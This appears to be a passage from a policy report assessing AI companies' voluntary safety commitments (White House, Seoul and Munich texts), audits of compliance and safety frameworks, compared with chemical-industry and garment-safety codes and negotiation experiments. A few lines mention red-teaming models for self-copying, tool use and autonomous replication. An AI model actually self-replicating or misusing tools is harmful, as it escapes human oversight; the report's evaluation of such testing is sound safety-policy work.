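| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The top figure is misleading because the researchers gave Anthropic all four points for marking content, although it made no audio or image models. Other companies got points the same way. Dropping those four items for every company lowers the average company score from 53 to 47 per cent. Among the eight companies that do make such models, the average for this promise was still 84 per cent, higher than for any other promise.

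The bottom figure depends on Palantir's score. In their table, Wang and colleagues give Palantir full marks for protecting model weights, but their introduction lists it among 11 companies with zero. Without Palantir's three points, the average is 17 per cent, the figure in the abstract.

### How the scorers decided

One item concerns the range of risks for which a company red-teams its models. The White House text lists five areas that need significant attention: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; tool use and control of physical equipment; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias. Amazon had described repeated red-teaming for safety, security, privacy, accuracy and fairness. The scorers gave it no point because they found no evidence that it had tested for self-copying or tool use.

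Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point. The reason given on Anthropic's score sheet is that it had red-teamed for national security, weapons, and trust and safety, which also leaves out tool use and self-copying. Elsewhere on the sheet, the scorers credit Anthropic with testing whether its models could replicate on their own, so it probably did cover more of the list than Amazon. But a stricter reader could have failed both Anthropic and Amazon.

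Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item and agreed on 76 per cent of them, and the whole team then settled the rest. That level of agreement is not especially reassuring, since two people tossing coins would agree on about half. The researchers mostly blame the ambiguous wording of the promises, and they are probably right. For instance, they had to decide what counts as protecting children. Meta got that point for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

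### Did the list of signatories predict anything?

The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent. The four companies whose chief executives came to the May meeting took the top four places. Companies may be more likely to keep promises they helped to write, but the way the White House chose whom to invite could also explain the scores. It had invited the companies with the most advanced models, which already had safety teams and published long reports about their models. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the first group's business practices were closer to the text from the start.

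Inflection is an exception among the early signatories, with 37 per cent, though most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, divided the companies even more clearly. Its six members averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. The Forum publishes guidance on how to carry out voluntary commitments, so its members may simply be better at documenting what they do.

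### From Bletchley to Seoul

In November 2023 the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed to identify shared risks from AI and build policies to deal with them. The declaration was thin and placed no duties on companies.

Four leading developers made a separate promise at the summit to let governments test their models before release. This promise was more specific, but it had no date or agreed form of access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, citing Politico, reports that by late April 2024 three of the four had not given the British government's testing institute the access they had promised.

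The next text was more concrete because of an idea from outside government. In 2023 METR, the model-testing organisation, proposed that companies set danger levels for their models in advance and decide what they would do at each level. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed the idea first among nine practices for companies to consider, calling it "responsible capability scaling".

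At a second summit in Seoul, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to write policies of this kind. Each would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. Anyone could check whether a company had done so by looking for the document on its website.

The rest of the text is looser. The eight numbered paragraphs in AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), use the words "as appropriate" four times. Companies promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds for intolerable risk, but they set those thresholds themselves, so a company could avoid ever having to stop by setting them high. The text does not specify who would check compliance and includes no penalty for breaking the commitments.

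Governments could have limited companies' freedom to set their own risk thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes a plan for countries to develop proposals for shared thresholds before the French summit. The summit ended without shared thresholds, so companies kept using their own.

### Who delivered by the deadline

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published frameworks when they signed in Seoul. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. This bunching is the best evidence in these audits that a deadline affects at least when companies act. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI signed just before the deadline, as MLex (2025) reported on 7 February.

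The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original 16 companies nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. These included Meta, which had published a framework, and xAI, which had published a draft, so the Midas Project was judging the documents' contents as well as checking that they existed. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

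METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) gives a more lenient count, in which 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. By this count, ten of the original 16 companies had published a framework ten months after the deadline.

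No complete count exists from late 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still published nothing by June 2026. They were then 16 months late, and no government had penalised them for it.

### What the frameworks leave out

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. The researchers took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies hadn't promised in Seoul to meet those industries' standards, so a low score doesn't mean that a company broke its word.

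The comparison between companies is more useful. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, which weakens the excuse that better frameworks are not yet possible.

The gaps were largest where a company would have to limit its own discretion. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Most scored close to zero for commitments to look for dangers that nobody has identified yet. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. For big decisions such as pausing development, most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". The companies may have taken the second phrase from the Seoul text, but their lawyers would probably have added it anyway.

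In METR's table of the frameworks' contents, all 12 provide for accountability and updates, nine have conditions for halting a model's release, and eight have conditions for halting its development. The four without conditions for halting development are from Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI, which had earlier signed a text about not developing a model "at all" in the extreme case. METR records only whether an element is present, so even the other eight may have very weak conditions.

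The Seoul signatories also promised to explain publicly any change in their approach. This matters because frameworks change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of such frameworks with what companies announced at the time. In one case, Anthropic removed a commitment to delete model weights. It announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments in general, but did not mention this one.

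Anthropic had also described its security audits in some detail, including independent validation, sampling of controls and tests by renowned outside experts. In a later companion document, it says in one sentence that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. It may be doing the same work, but outsiders now have much less detail to check that work against.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro complaint

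Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported two weeks later that critics thought this broke both the White House and the Seoul promises. Google had called the release experimental. It published a short report, or *model card*, in mid-April, and on 28 April it added a mention of outside testers without naming them.

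In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its word, in an open letter organised by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. The letter, *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), calls the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". PauseAI's background notes, *Open Letter Background Information*, are more careful, accusing Google of violating only the spirit of the first Seoul paragraph, on assessing risks before release, but of explicitly violating the eighth. In that paragraph, companies promise to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. Google had refused to tell reporters whether any government had tested this one.

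Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It told TIME that the British government's AI Security Institute and other outsiders took part in "rigorous safety checks" on its models, including Gemini 2.5. But the institute did not have access to Gemini 2.5 before its release.

Google has a reasonable defence on the first paragraph. A company must assess its model before deploying it, but it only has to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and the text sets no deadline for publishing the results. The text also doesn't define deployment, so Google could argue that an experimental release did not count. That argument is weak when anyone can use the model, but the text doesn't exclude it.

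The complaint about the eighth paragraph is much stronger. That paragraph has no deadline either, but Google had declined to answer when asked directly. Google arguably kept the promise in August, when it finally named the institute in a statement, but this was five months after the release and only after 60 lawmakers had complained.

Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records that in July a member of parliament asked the government that had convened the Seoul talks for its assessment of Google's compliance. The minister, Feryal Clark, answered that the government expected all signatories to "stand by their agreements" and that the institute was in discussions with all the major developers, but she did not say whether Google had complied. There was no agreed body to check compliance, so journalists, campaigners and Google each reached their own conclusion.

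### The safety ratings of 2026

The newest ratings, in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, cover much more than the Seoul promise. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3, using evidence on 37 indicators that the institute collected up to 3 June. The earlier scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice |
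|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | Signed, framework published | Signed |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | Signed, framework published | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | Signed, framework published | Signed |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | Signed, framework published | Refused |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) | Signed, no framework | No public position |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) | Not signed | No public position |
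| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | Signed, framework published | Safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | Not signed | No public position |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 (F) | Signed, no framework | Signed |

Whether a company signed is a poor guide to its score. Mistral signed both texts and came last, behind two Chinese companies that signed neither. Meta refused to sign the EU code and came fourth. The three highest-scoring companies signed both texts, but they also had the highest scores before the EU code existed.

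Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03 and crossed a grade boundary, whereas xAI's score nearly halved.

The index is also partly circular. Its 37 indicators include signing the Seoul commitments, signing the EU code and answering the institute's own survey. Another indicator is whether a company's people endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organised against building superintelligence. A company that is careful in the laboratory but disagrees with the institute about policy would lose some credit. But these indicators are a small part of the index, and they can't explain why Mistral scored so badly, since it had signed both texts.

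In its most important finding, the institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approach danger levels. *Silent Revision* quotes a passage from Anthropic's revised policy under which the company will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Whether Anthropic must stop may therefore depend on how well its competitors are doing.

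Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The timing supports this reading. A promise to stop at a dangerous level is easy to keep while every model is far below that level. In the first half of 2026, according to the institute, companies had models that they judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions, and stopping would have been expensive.

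### The Munich election accord

At the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, technology companies announced an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024), an Associated Press story, counted 20 signatories at launch, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and Musk's X. By February 2025 there were 27. The companies promised "reasonable precautions" but did not promise to ban or remove deceptive deepfakes. The accord covered only the 2024 elections, and the companies did not have to produce anything by the time it ended.

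Three months after the accord's launch, policymakers and researchers told CyberScoop that they had not seen enough concrete action. The companies would have had difficulty proving them wrong because the accord lacked "concrete benchmarks for progress", as an article in Just Security later put it.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed the results of the pledge after a year. The centre, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked the companies what they had done and rated how substantive and complete their answers were. It concluded that voluntary commitments are no substitute for enforceable rules and outside oversight.

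That conclusion may be right, but the review is weak evidence of what the companies did. The Brennan Center says in *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) that it assumed good faith and accepted the companies' written claims as true. It did not check them against outside information. A company that did a great deal but described it in two lines would therefore do worse in the review than one that did little but described it well.

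Part of Amazon's reply, in the collection published by the Brennan Center (2025), describes how the company encrypts its customers' data and the certificate it had received for managing AI risks. Both are sensible for a cloud company, and Amazon was free to mention them under an accord about reasonable precautions, but neither would stop a faked recording of a candidate.

### Specific promises and open-ended ones

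If precise wording makes companies keep their promises, the precise items in a text should score higher than the vague ones. The item scores from the White House study can be used to test this, and the Seoul framework adds the only item with a deadline.

| Promise | Type | Companies that did it |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | Specific and public | 16 of 16 |
| Include AI in existing rewards for reporting flaws | Specific and public | 7 of 16 |
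| Report safety evaluations | Specific and public | 5 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Specific, usually secret | 1 or 2 of 16 |
| Advance AI safety research | Open-ended | 12 of 16 |
| Protect children | Open-ended | 11 of 16 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Open-ended | 2 of 16 |
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Specific, public and dated | 10 of the first 16, some of them late or in draft |

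Companies did no better on the specific promises than on the vague ones. They got credit for advancing safety research more than twice as often as for reporting their safety evaluations. This is partly because Wang and colleagues scored vague promises leniently, giving a point for any constructive step. Where they required more, as with empowering safety teams, almost every company failed. The score for an open-ended promise therefore depends heavily on who scores it.

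Whether companies keep a commitment seems to depend more on how much keeping it could hurt them than on how precisely it is worded. Every company reports what its models can do, since that is also advertising, but far fewer report the results of safety tests, which may embarrass them.

The dated promise did only a little better than the White House average of 53 per cent. But it was a harder test, because companies had to write a new document, and only three of the 16 had one when they signed. One example can't show what deadlines do in general, but it suggests that they help much more with whether and when a document appears than with what the company puts in it. The same may well happen with the accord companies' promise to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, which Stan reported.

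The wording of the commitments had a much clearer effect on how easily they could be audited. The Midas Project could grade the Seoul signatories within nine days of the deadline. For the White House promises, researchers had to devise 30 items to score, and then disagreed about a quarter of the scores. For the Munich accord, the Brennan Center had to ask the companies what they had done.

### Would they have done it anyway?

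A company that keeps a commitment may have planned to do the same thing anyway. Anthropic published its framework eight months before the Seoul text, and Magic published its own in 2024, before it signed anything. If most signatories were like these two, the audits would show good compliance even though the text had not changed their behavior.

The rush of publications before the Paris summit suggests that the commitments did have some effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are unlikely to have all finished their frameworks in the same few days by chance. Still, each might have published something similar later in 2025 without the commitments, perhaps to prepare for the EU's AI Act. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, which would help a little, though companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

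Auditors also see only what companies publish. This affects the scores for protecting model weights most, because a lab that described its defences in detail would help thieves. Some of the 10 or 11 companies that scored zero on that promise may have excellent security. Others have hardly any weights to protect, since they mostly use models that other companies built. Their scores do not distinguish them from a company that signed and did nothing.

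Audits overstate a text's effect when they count things that companies would have done anyway, and understate it when they miss what companies do in private. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the average of 53 per cent is not even a rough estimate of how much the White House promises achieved.

A comparison with similar companies that did not sign would be better, but there are few, because almost every large Western developer signed the Seoul text. The two companies in the 2026 index that did not, Alibaba and DeepSeek, work under Chinese regulation and publish less in English, so any difference between them and the signatories could have several causes.

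The comparison is also getting harder because firms now have a legal reason to publish the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. Since January 2026, a California law has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that a violation can cost up to a million dollars, although it is legally unclear what would count as one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached.

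## Statistical studies and comparisons of voluntary codes

Researchers can compare members of a voluntary code with non-members much more easily in the American chemical industry than among AI developers. In 1990, about 130 chemical companies followed the industry's code and more than a thousand did not. Federal law required larger plants in both groups to report their toxic emissions every year.

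### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies soon started a programme called Responsible Care. According to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, the industry had adopted versions of it in 45 countries by 2000. The American version began in October 1989. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose board consisted of chemical executives, required its members to adopt the code or leave.

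King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, explain why chemical firms acted together. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at a careless firm also hurt careful firms.

The Responsible Care code was far longer than the White House accord, with ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it didn't specify how much a company had to achieve. Members had to make "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association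 could revoke a firm's membership but had never done so over Responsible Care.

### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, they weighted each of 246 chemicals by the inverse of the smallest spill that a company must report. A chemical with a one-pound threshold thus counted 5,000 times as much per pound as one with a 5,000-pound threshold.

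Big plants also pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For every year and line of business, King and Lenox estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit, and then calculated:

> relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than its peers, and a plant whose score fell over the year had improved relative to them.

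In King and Lenox's main regressions, members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each plant or firm only with itself over time. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. They concluded that members had improved no faster than non-members, and were cautious about claiming that the programme had made members worse.

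The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members reduced theirs faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the code's benefit.

A deeper problem is that firms chose whether to join. If the companies that joined were the ones that found pollution hardest to cut, they would have improved slowly under any code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with *instrumental variables*, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but do not otherwise affect the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might push the whole company into the programme, but it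 would not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. That figure is uncertain because their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which used a smaller sample, found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. Neither version suggests that the code reduced pollution much.

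Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies published between 1999 and 2007 and found that other voluntary programmes also fell short of expectations, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). *Study* also reports that specific and challenging goals led to better performance. That sounds plausible, but a numerical target does not guarantee better performance. The US government's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut certain releases by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995, and economists still disagree about whether participants cut more than other firms did.

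### Who joins a code that expels nobody

King and Lenox also looked at which firms belonged to the chemical association. Members were larger and better known than other firms. They were also dirtier than other firms in the same line of business, and they worked in dirtier lines. Economists call this *adverse selection*. When any firm can join, membership is worth most to firms with something to hide. After an accident, a member could tell a court or a newspaper that it had followed accepted practice.

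But "joins" overstates this finding. Most of the 1990 members had belonged to the association before it adopted the code, and would have had to resign to avoid it. King and Lenox found little evidence that firms entering or leaving later differed from the rest. Their data show that a code without penalties failed to drive dirty firms out, but not that it attracted them.

Comparing several codes gives better evidence. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises a study by Lenox and Jennifer Nash of four trade association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Members of at least one programme tended to be the more polluting firms, while members of another tended to be the cleaner ones. The programmes that did not attract polluters had a history of expelling members who broke the rules.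 Lenox treats expulsion as a likely but unproven explanation, which is right because the four programmes differ in many other ways.

Chemical distributors, which buy chemicals from manufacturers and deliver them to customers, have had their own code since 1991. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that their association suspended several members for missing its first self-assessment deadline, in July 1992. It later expelled three companies that refused to have their policies checked and nine that refused an on-site inspection.

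The distributors probably had commercial reasons for being stricter. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how their distributors handled chemicals, and many distributors were tired of a different audit from every supplier. A common inspection saved them trouble, and a distributor that failed it could lose business. Nash suspects that codes work best when large, well-known companies impose them on the firms they trade with. In one set of interviews she describes, all 16 chemical companies had begun auditing their carriers, although the code's effect inside their own plants varied widely.

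### Fewer accidents

The main evidence in favour of Responsible Care concerns accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. When they instead matched each member plant with a similar plant outside the programme, they estimated a much smaller reduction of 0.66.

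In the raw figures, members had the higher accident rate. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides the pair presented, gives 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year for members and 1.12 for non-members. The benefit appears only after they estimate how many accidents members' plants would have had without the programme. They put that at 4.31 per 100 plants, a number nobody can observe. The sample contained only 304 accidents, and the main result is significant only by the loosest of the usual tests. The programme may well have prevented accidents, but 69 per cent is a shaky estimate of how many.

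If both findings are right, the same code, which carried no penalties, made plants safer but not cleaner. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a sensible explanation. Explosions cost companies money in lawsuits and insurance, and managers can prevent some of them by being more careful. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals involved, so companies gained little by doing so.

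The White House study of AI companies suggested something similar, as signatories were most willing to do what was least burdensome. On this view, the accord's clause against models hacking into other people's systems has a fair chance of success, because a lab whose model does so may be sued. Labs would be less likely to keep a promise to delay a profitable model because, as with cutting unregulated pollution, no law requires it.

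Responsible Care may also have achieved its founders' main aim, which was to protect the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one firm's accident did more harm to other chemical companies after a major crisis, and less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. A code can evidently provide this protection without reducing the industry's emissions.

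### What outside certification added

Critics of Responsible Care had long asked for independent checks. An industry spokesman told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a modernised management system and a security programme with third-party verification had replaced the old codes. From 2005 every member needed a certificate from an outside body.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a separate analysis of 1,460 plants, found no significant effect on accidents.

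A likely reason is that the later certificates, like the voluntary reviews the association had offered since 1994, concerned management systems. Nash writes that in the voluntary reviews a team confirmed that a company had a written plan for, say, a chemical spill on the road, but did not evaluate whether the plan would work. About half the members had already gone through a voluntary review by July 2000, so the new rule may have changed less than it seemed to.

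This is bad news for the accord, whose outside auditors will also judge each company against its own intentions. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, King still lists impartial evaluation as a feature of successful programmes, alongside pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. An auditor's report probably needs somebody outside the industry who will act on it.

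### Two agreements after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013, a building housing several clothing factories collapsed near Dhaka, Bangladesh. Reinecke and Donaghey put the death toll at 1,129 workers. Western clothing companies responded with two rival agreements, which are the closest thing in the history of voluntary codes to a test of whether it matters who drafts them.

Trade unions and labour campaigners already had a draft safety agreement, which PVH and Tchibo had signed in 2012 and which was to take effect once four companies had joined. After the Rana Plaza factory collapse in April 2013, the unions gave brands until 15 May to sign a new version, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Three weeks left the brands little time to write a competing document, so the unions had the same advantage that Zuckerberg would have at the White House. They also had much more public anger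 behind them.

Gap offered to sign if the unions changed the clause on settling disputes in court. The unions kept the clause, and Gap did not sign. In July, Gap, Walmart and other mostly North American companies announced the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose terms they had drafted without unions.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who negotiated | Global and Bangladeshi unions with clothing brands | Retailers and clothing brands |
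| Who governed | Equal numbers of union and company representatives, with a chair from the International Labour Organization | A board of company representatives and outside members |
| Main obligations | Independent inspections, help with the cost of repairs, and no orders for factories that refuse to make them | Inspections, training, a helpline, access to loans, and no orders for factories that refuse repairs |
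| Who could enforce it | Unions, through binding arbitration | The member companies |
| Signatories | More than 200 companies, mostly European | 29 companies at most |
| Factories | About 1,600 | About 700 |
| Repairs reported by late 2018 | About 90 per cent of the hazards found at first inspection | 93 per cent of required repairs |

Donaghey and Reinecke (2018), in *When Industrial Democracy Meets Corporate Social Responsibility*, use the pair to contrast two approaches to protecting workers. Under corporate social responsibility, workers mostly receive what companies decide to give them, while industrial democracy lets the people affected by the rules help make them. *What can we make of transnational industrial democracy*, published in The Loop, likewise stresses that the Accord represented workers' interests independently of the companies' interests. But few Bangladeshi garment workers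 belonged to a union, so the unions involved spoke for many people who had not chosen them.

In 2016 the unions brought arbitration cases in The Hague against two brands, which they accused of failing to make their suppliers carry out repairs. Both brands settled, one of them for 2.3 million dollars. Nobody outside the Alliance's membership could have brought such a case against Walmart.

The Accord also attracted several times as many companies as the Alliance, although it required more of them. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe a tension in every voluntary programme between attracting members and keeping standards up, and the Accord did lose Gap and Walmart over enforcement. But unions and customers would have punished the European brands for refusing, so signing was less damaging for them.

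### Why the repair figures settle little

The Alliance had slightly better repair figures, but these figures alone do not show that unions and arbitration made no difference or that companies write better safety rules.

The firms that chose each agreement differed. American companies worried more about lawsuits at home, and they may also have bought from different kinds of factory. If the Alliance's suppliers were larger or newer, they would have found repairs easier under either agreement. Some factories supplied members of both groups, so one new fire door could count towards both totals.

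The two agreements also influenced each other. They used a common set of minimum standards for inspections, and newspapers that covered one compared it with the other. The Alliance might have done much less without the Accord. To find out what a company-drafted agreement achieves alone, a researcher would need to study one in a country without an Accord.

The Accord and the Alliance each published their own figures, and a percentage of repairs counts a missing exit sign the same as a cracked column. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, whereas brands and unions renewed the Accord and later extended the model to Pakistan. This matters at least as much as a difference of three percentage points in repair rates, because a building that was safe in 2018 will not stay safe if nobody inspects it.

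### Counting topics in AI ethics documents

Researchers who study AI principles have far more texts than the two in Bangladesh, but they know much less about the results. In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (2021), Daniel Schiff and colleagues examined 112 documents from 25 countries, published between 2016 and mid-2019. They recorded which of 25 ethical topics each document covered and how thoroughly, and compared how participatory the drafting had been.

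Governments and non-governmental organisations covered more topics than companies did and engaged more with law and regulation. Their drafting processes were also more participatory. Consulting more people probably does add topics, since a trade unionist will raise jobs and a disability campaigner will raise access. But the type of organisation could explain both patterns. A government has to think about unemployment whether or not it consults anyone, while a software company has less reason to mention it. Separating the two explanations would require comparing companies that consulted widely with companies that did not.

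Covering many topics also does not give a code depth. The ten Dumfries headings range over work, education, the environment and the fair sharing of benefits, while the White House accord deals almost entirely with the safety of frontier models. A researcher who counted topics would rank Dumfries higher, yet a company would have to do more to keep the accord. Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators badges and laptops covers one topic but is firmer than either text. Even a thorough discussion of a topic can leave out who must act on it.

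The 2025 comparisons of safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues and by METR come closer to measuring depth. But companies wrote all the frameworks themselves, so the scores cannot show whether other drafters would have written stricter ones.

### From chemical plants to frontier labs

The finding about expulsion probably applies to AI labs too. A lab with a poor safety record gains more respectability by signing than a lab with a good one, and the accord has no procedure for removing signatories. But the White House chose which companies to invite, whereas a chemical company could apply to join its trade association. A convenor can keep weak performers out by not inviting them, as long as it cares more about standards than about famous names.

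Having only a few firms helps in some ways, because the executives of six companies can watch one another closely and each company has a large share of the industry's reputation to lose. King and Lenox mention the American nuclear power industry, whose self-regulatory institute had fewer members than the chemical association. According to the political scientist Joseph Rees, the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It twice passed its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

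The nuclear companies had two advantages that the labs lack. Regulation limited competition between power companies, so a cautious one did not lose customers to a faster rival, and a regulator backed their code. *Industry Self-regulation Under Government Intervention* (Mendoza, Dekker and Wielhouwer, 2019) similarly found that membership of industry bodies was associated with fewer violations of the law where the government backed those bodies. The EU's code of practice now has such backing, but the accord does not. Expulsion is also a weaker threat in a small group. A chemical association with 160 members can lose one without much embarrassment, but if the White House removed Google from the accord, people might well doubt the accord rather than Google.

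Technology also changes faster in AI. King and Lenox could follow the same 246 chemicals for ten years, and a fire door that met the Bangladeshi standard in 2014 still stops a fire. But a test of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen may be too easy within a year. Unless somebody keeps revising the tests, a lab can comply fully with a code that no longer covers the main danger.

Measurement is the hardest part of these studies to repeat for AI. The chemical studies were possible because a law unrelated to Responsible Care required both members and non-members to report their emissions in pounds. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable register of harm, and the worst harms that labs worry about have not happened, so a careless lab can have as clean a record as a careful one for years. Even with data on nearly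 3,000 plants and 304 accidents, economists' estimates of Responsible Care's effect differed more than fourfold. With six labs and a handful of disclosed incidents, the same methods could not detect even a large effect.

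## Experiments on first drafts, proposers and closed doors

Chemical companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, but experimenters can randomly assign who makes the first offer or writes the text. Most of the negotiators in these experiments are students and paid volunteers. Researchers have also studied one real committee, at the US Federal Reserve, whose members learned in 1993 that their private discussions were on record.

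### First offers

In the three experiments reported in *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001), buyers and sellers bargained over a price. Whoever made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better deal, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. Psychologists call this effect *anchoring*. People adjust too little from the first number they hear.

Galinsky's explanation, in *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* (HBS Working Knowledge), is that a high number makes people look for merits and a low one makes them look for faults. Estate agents who saw a high list price for a house thought more about its spacious rooms and less about its small yard. Mechanics who heard a low value for a car noticed its worn belts rather than its low mileage. Both groups valued houses or cars for a living, so experience evidently doesn't remove the effect.

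Kolenda, in *Make the First Offer During a Negotiation*, quotes a finding that across many experiments, each extra dollar in the first offer added roughly 50 cents to the final price. The figure is second-hand, but even half that effect would matter in a real negotiation.

In Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments, the advantage of making the first offer disappeared when the other negotiator focused on something that contradicted the offer, such as the first mover's alternatives, the worst price the first mover would accept, or their own target. Later researchers found the first-offer effect in several cultures and between negotiators of unequal power. But according to Columbia Business School, going first works best for people who know what the item is worth to the market, to the other side and to themselves, and a badly informed first mover can end up with less. *Winning a battle but losing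 the war* adds that an aggressive opening may annoy the other side and damage the negotiator's reputation in later dealings.

Only some clauses in a safety text resemble prices. If a draft required tests 30 days before release, a lab that wanted longer would probably ask for 45 or 60 days rather than 180. But the September accord had no dates or thresholds to anchor anyone, and there is no obvious midpoint between an auditor the company hires and one the government appoints.

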